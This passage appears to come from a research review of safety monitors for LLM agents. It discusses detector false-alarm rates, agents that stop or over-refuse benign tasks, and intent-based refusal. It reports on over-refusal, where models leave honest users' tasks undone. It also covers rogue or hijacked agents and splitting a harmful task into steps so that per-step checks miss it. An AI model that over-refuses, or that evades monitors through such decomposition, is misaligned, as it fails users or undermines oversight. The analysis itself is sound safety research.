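| Detector | Harmful sessions stopped | Benign sessions stopped | Correct alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 50,000 |
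| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 14,990 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% | 9,990 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 5,999 |
| Catches 95.6%, wrongly flags 10% | 956 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 102,100 |

Cutting false flags by 90% would raise the share of correct alarms to nearly half, while catching every harmful session would barely change it. Even though eleven of every twelve people the first detector stops are innocent, it is still worth having because about 8% of its alarms are correct, which is above the 2% threshold. If H were 10, the threshold would be 9%, and stopping on every alarm would do more harm than good.

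If it stopped sessions automatically, the monitor in the last row would do more harm than good even with H at 50. It could still help choose which sessions to examine more closely, and a stricter setting would lower its false flag rate. Pramod and colleagues caution that strong AUC scores don't mean their monitors are ready to control real traffic. They also avoided F1 scores, which depend on how common misuse is in the test set.

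Most published tests contain a much higher share of attacks than a provider would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then took a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and tested it at an attack rate of 2%. Fewer than 8% of its alerts were correct. When they changed only how many of the benign sessions looked suspicious, the share of correct alerts ranged from 4% to 12%. This matters for decomposed tasks because their benign twins look suspicious.

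A monitor's alerts are less likely to be correct when misuse is rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a monitor caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one session in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

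A provider might respond by requiring more than one signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. For an agent, an alarm could trigger a closer review instead of a refusal. If that review caught 90% of the harmful sessions it received and wrongly flagged 10% of the benign ones, 810 correct and 999 false alarms would remain from the first detector. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, since the review may well make the same mistakes as the first detector.

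All of this assumes that the agent or monitor produces probabilities worth comparing with a threshold. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, found that most gave overconfident ratings near the extremes, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. A developer can't reliably apply a 2% threshold to a model that rates actions as either almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful.

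### How often agents stop and ask

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on *AgentAbstain*, handling both the sound task and the flawed one correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but held back on only 59.1% of the flawed ones, so they erred more towards action than towards over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only exception, at 76.5% and 79.0% respectively. The flaws were mostly ambiguities, contradictions and broken tools rather than hidden malice, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

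In SEAM, reasoning made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ask more often when asking was appropriate. On harmful tasks, the model stopped and asked in 15% of runs without reasoning and 32% with it. It chose a safe alternative, such as a cooler pool, in another 5% of runs without reasoning and 6% with it. With reasoning, it still completed almost as many of the matching benign tasks.

More cautious models finish fewer tasks for honest users. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm in SEAM but left 21.6% of the benign twins undone, nearly always because it stopped. GPT-6.1 Sol, also at low effort, left 16.4% undone and caused harm in 3.6% of the harmful tasks. If causing harm in one task is 50 times as bad as leaving one benign task undone, Claude's extra caution is worthwhile only where more than about 3% of tasks are harmful. Some specialised uses may exceed that rate, but it would be very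 high for general office work.

Telling a model to be careful mostly changes how readily it refuses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They measured how well each model distinguished safe from unsafe requests separately from how readily it refused. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. More explicit instructions also increased refusals but didn't reliably help the models distinguish safe from unsafe requests. Prompts that emphasised clarification raised the share of clarifying responses from 32% to 47%.

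Those tests used single chat messages. In SEAM, where the agent has to connect facts from several pages, the one-sentence safety prompt did better. It lowered completion of the benign twins by only 3 to 5 percentage points and reduced harm by far more.

Interventions on a model's internal signals have a similar trade-off. In *TrustMI*, moderately lowering an agent's trust in everything it read reduced harmful behaviour and barely hurt most models' performance on benign tasks, but a stronger setting made some models overly cautious. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and Saha (2026) strengthened the signal associated with refusal. Unsafe tool calls nearly disappeared, but only at strengths that also suppressed benign tool use or degraded the model's output.

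Published refusal rates are hard to compare because researchers classify clarifying questions differently. *AgentAbstain* counts a request for clarification as declining to act, while Gupta and Tanwisuth do not count it as a refusal. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts it as an appropriate response to an ambiguous request.

### Whether agents should suspect ordinary requests

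Some researchers think the right response depends on what the user intends. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) argues that a model should help fully with a benign request, limit its help when the intent is unclear, and refuse or redirect when the request would directly support harm, even if the underlying task is the same. It finds that current models struggle to adjust their help this way. The timetable example strongly supports this position, because the son and the harasser want the same document, and an agent that ignores purpose must either help both or refuse both.

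OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) recommends training models on the safety of their output instead of having them decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way can answer an ambiguous question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details, without accusing the user of bad intent. It is also harder to deceive with a cover story, because a dangerous output is dangerous whatever reason the user gives for wanting it.

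Base rates support this second view, because a user who makes three ordinary requests is very likely to be innocent. A skilled harasser will also have a better explanation ready than a tired son who didn't expect to need one. If a model treats phrasing as evidence, it may make more errors about people who write abruptly or in a second language. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* goes furthest in giving users the benefit of the doubt. Its grading instructions count withholding help as over-refusal whenever an ambiguous request has a clear legitimate use. By that standard, an agent with only the harasser's requests to go on would be wrong to refuse him too.

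But splitting a harmful task into steps works precisely when the agent judges outputs one at a time. The agent would at least have to judge the combined output, and even then it couldn't leave dangerous details out of a timetable of someone's week, because the son needs every entry. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) includes partial compliance and redirection among its five response types. Such responses, which fall between full help and refusal, are easier to apply to an explanation of chemistry than to an email that the agent either sends or doesn't.

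The more promising compromise is to base caution on the action instead of the person. An agent could offer to copy in the person concerned whenever anyone asks it to send a private individual's movements to a third party. It wouldn't need to estimate whether the user is a harasser, and the check would take the son a few seconds. Some honest users would still object, such as a daughter whose father has dementia and no email address, so the agent would need another way to confirm the arrangement. A restraining order in the search results, however, is specific evidence about the people involved, and an agent that disregarded it to avoid seeming suspicious would fail to protect the woman named in the order.
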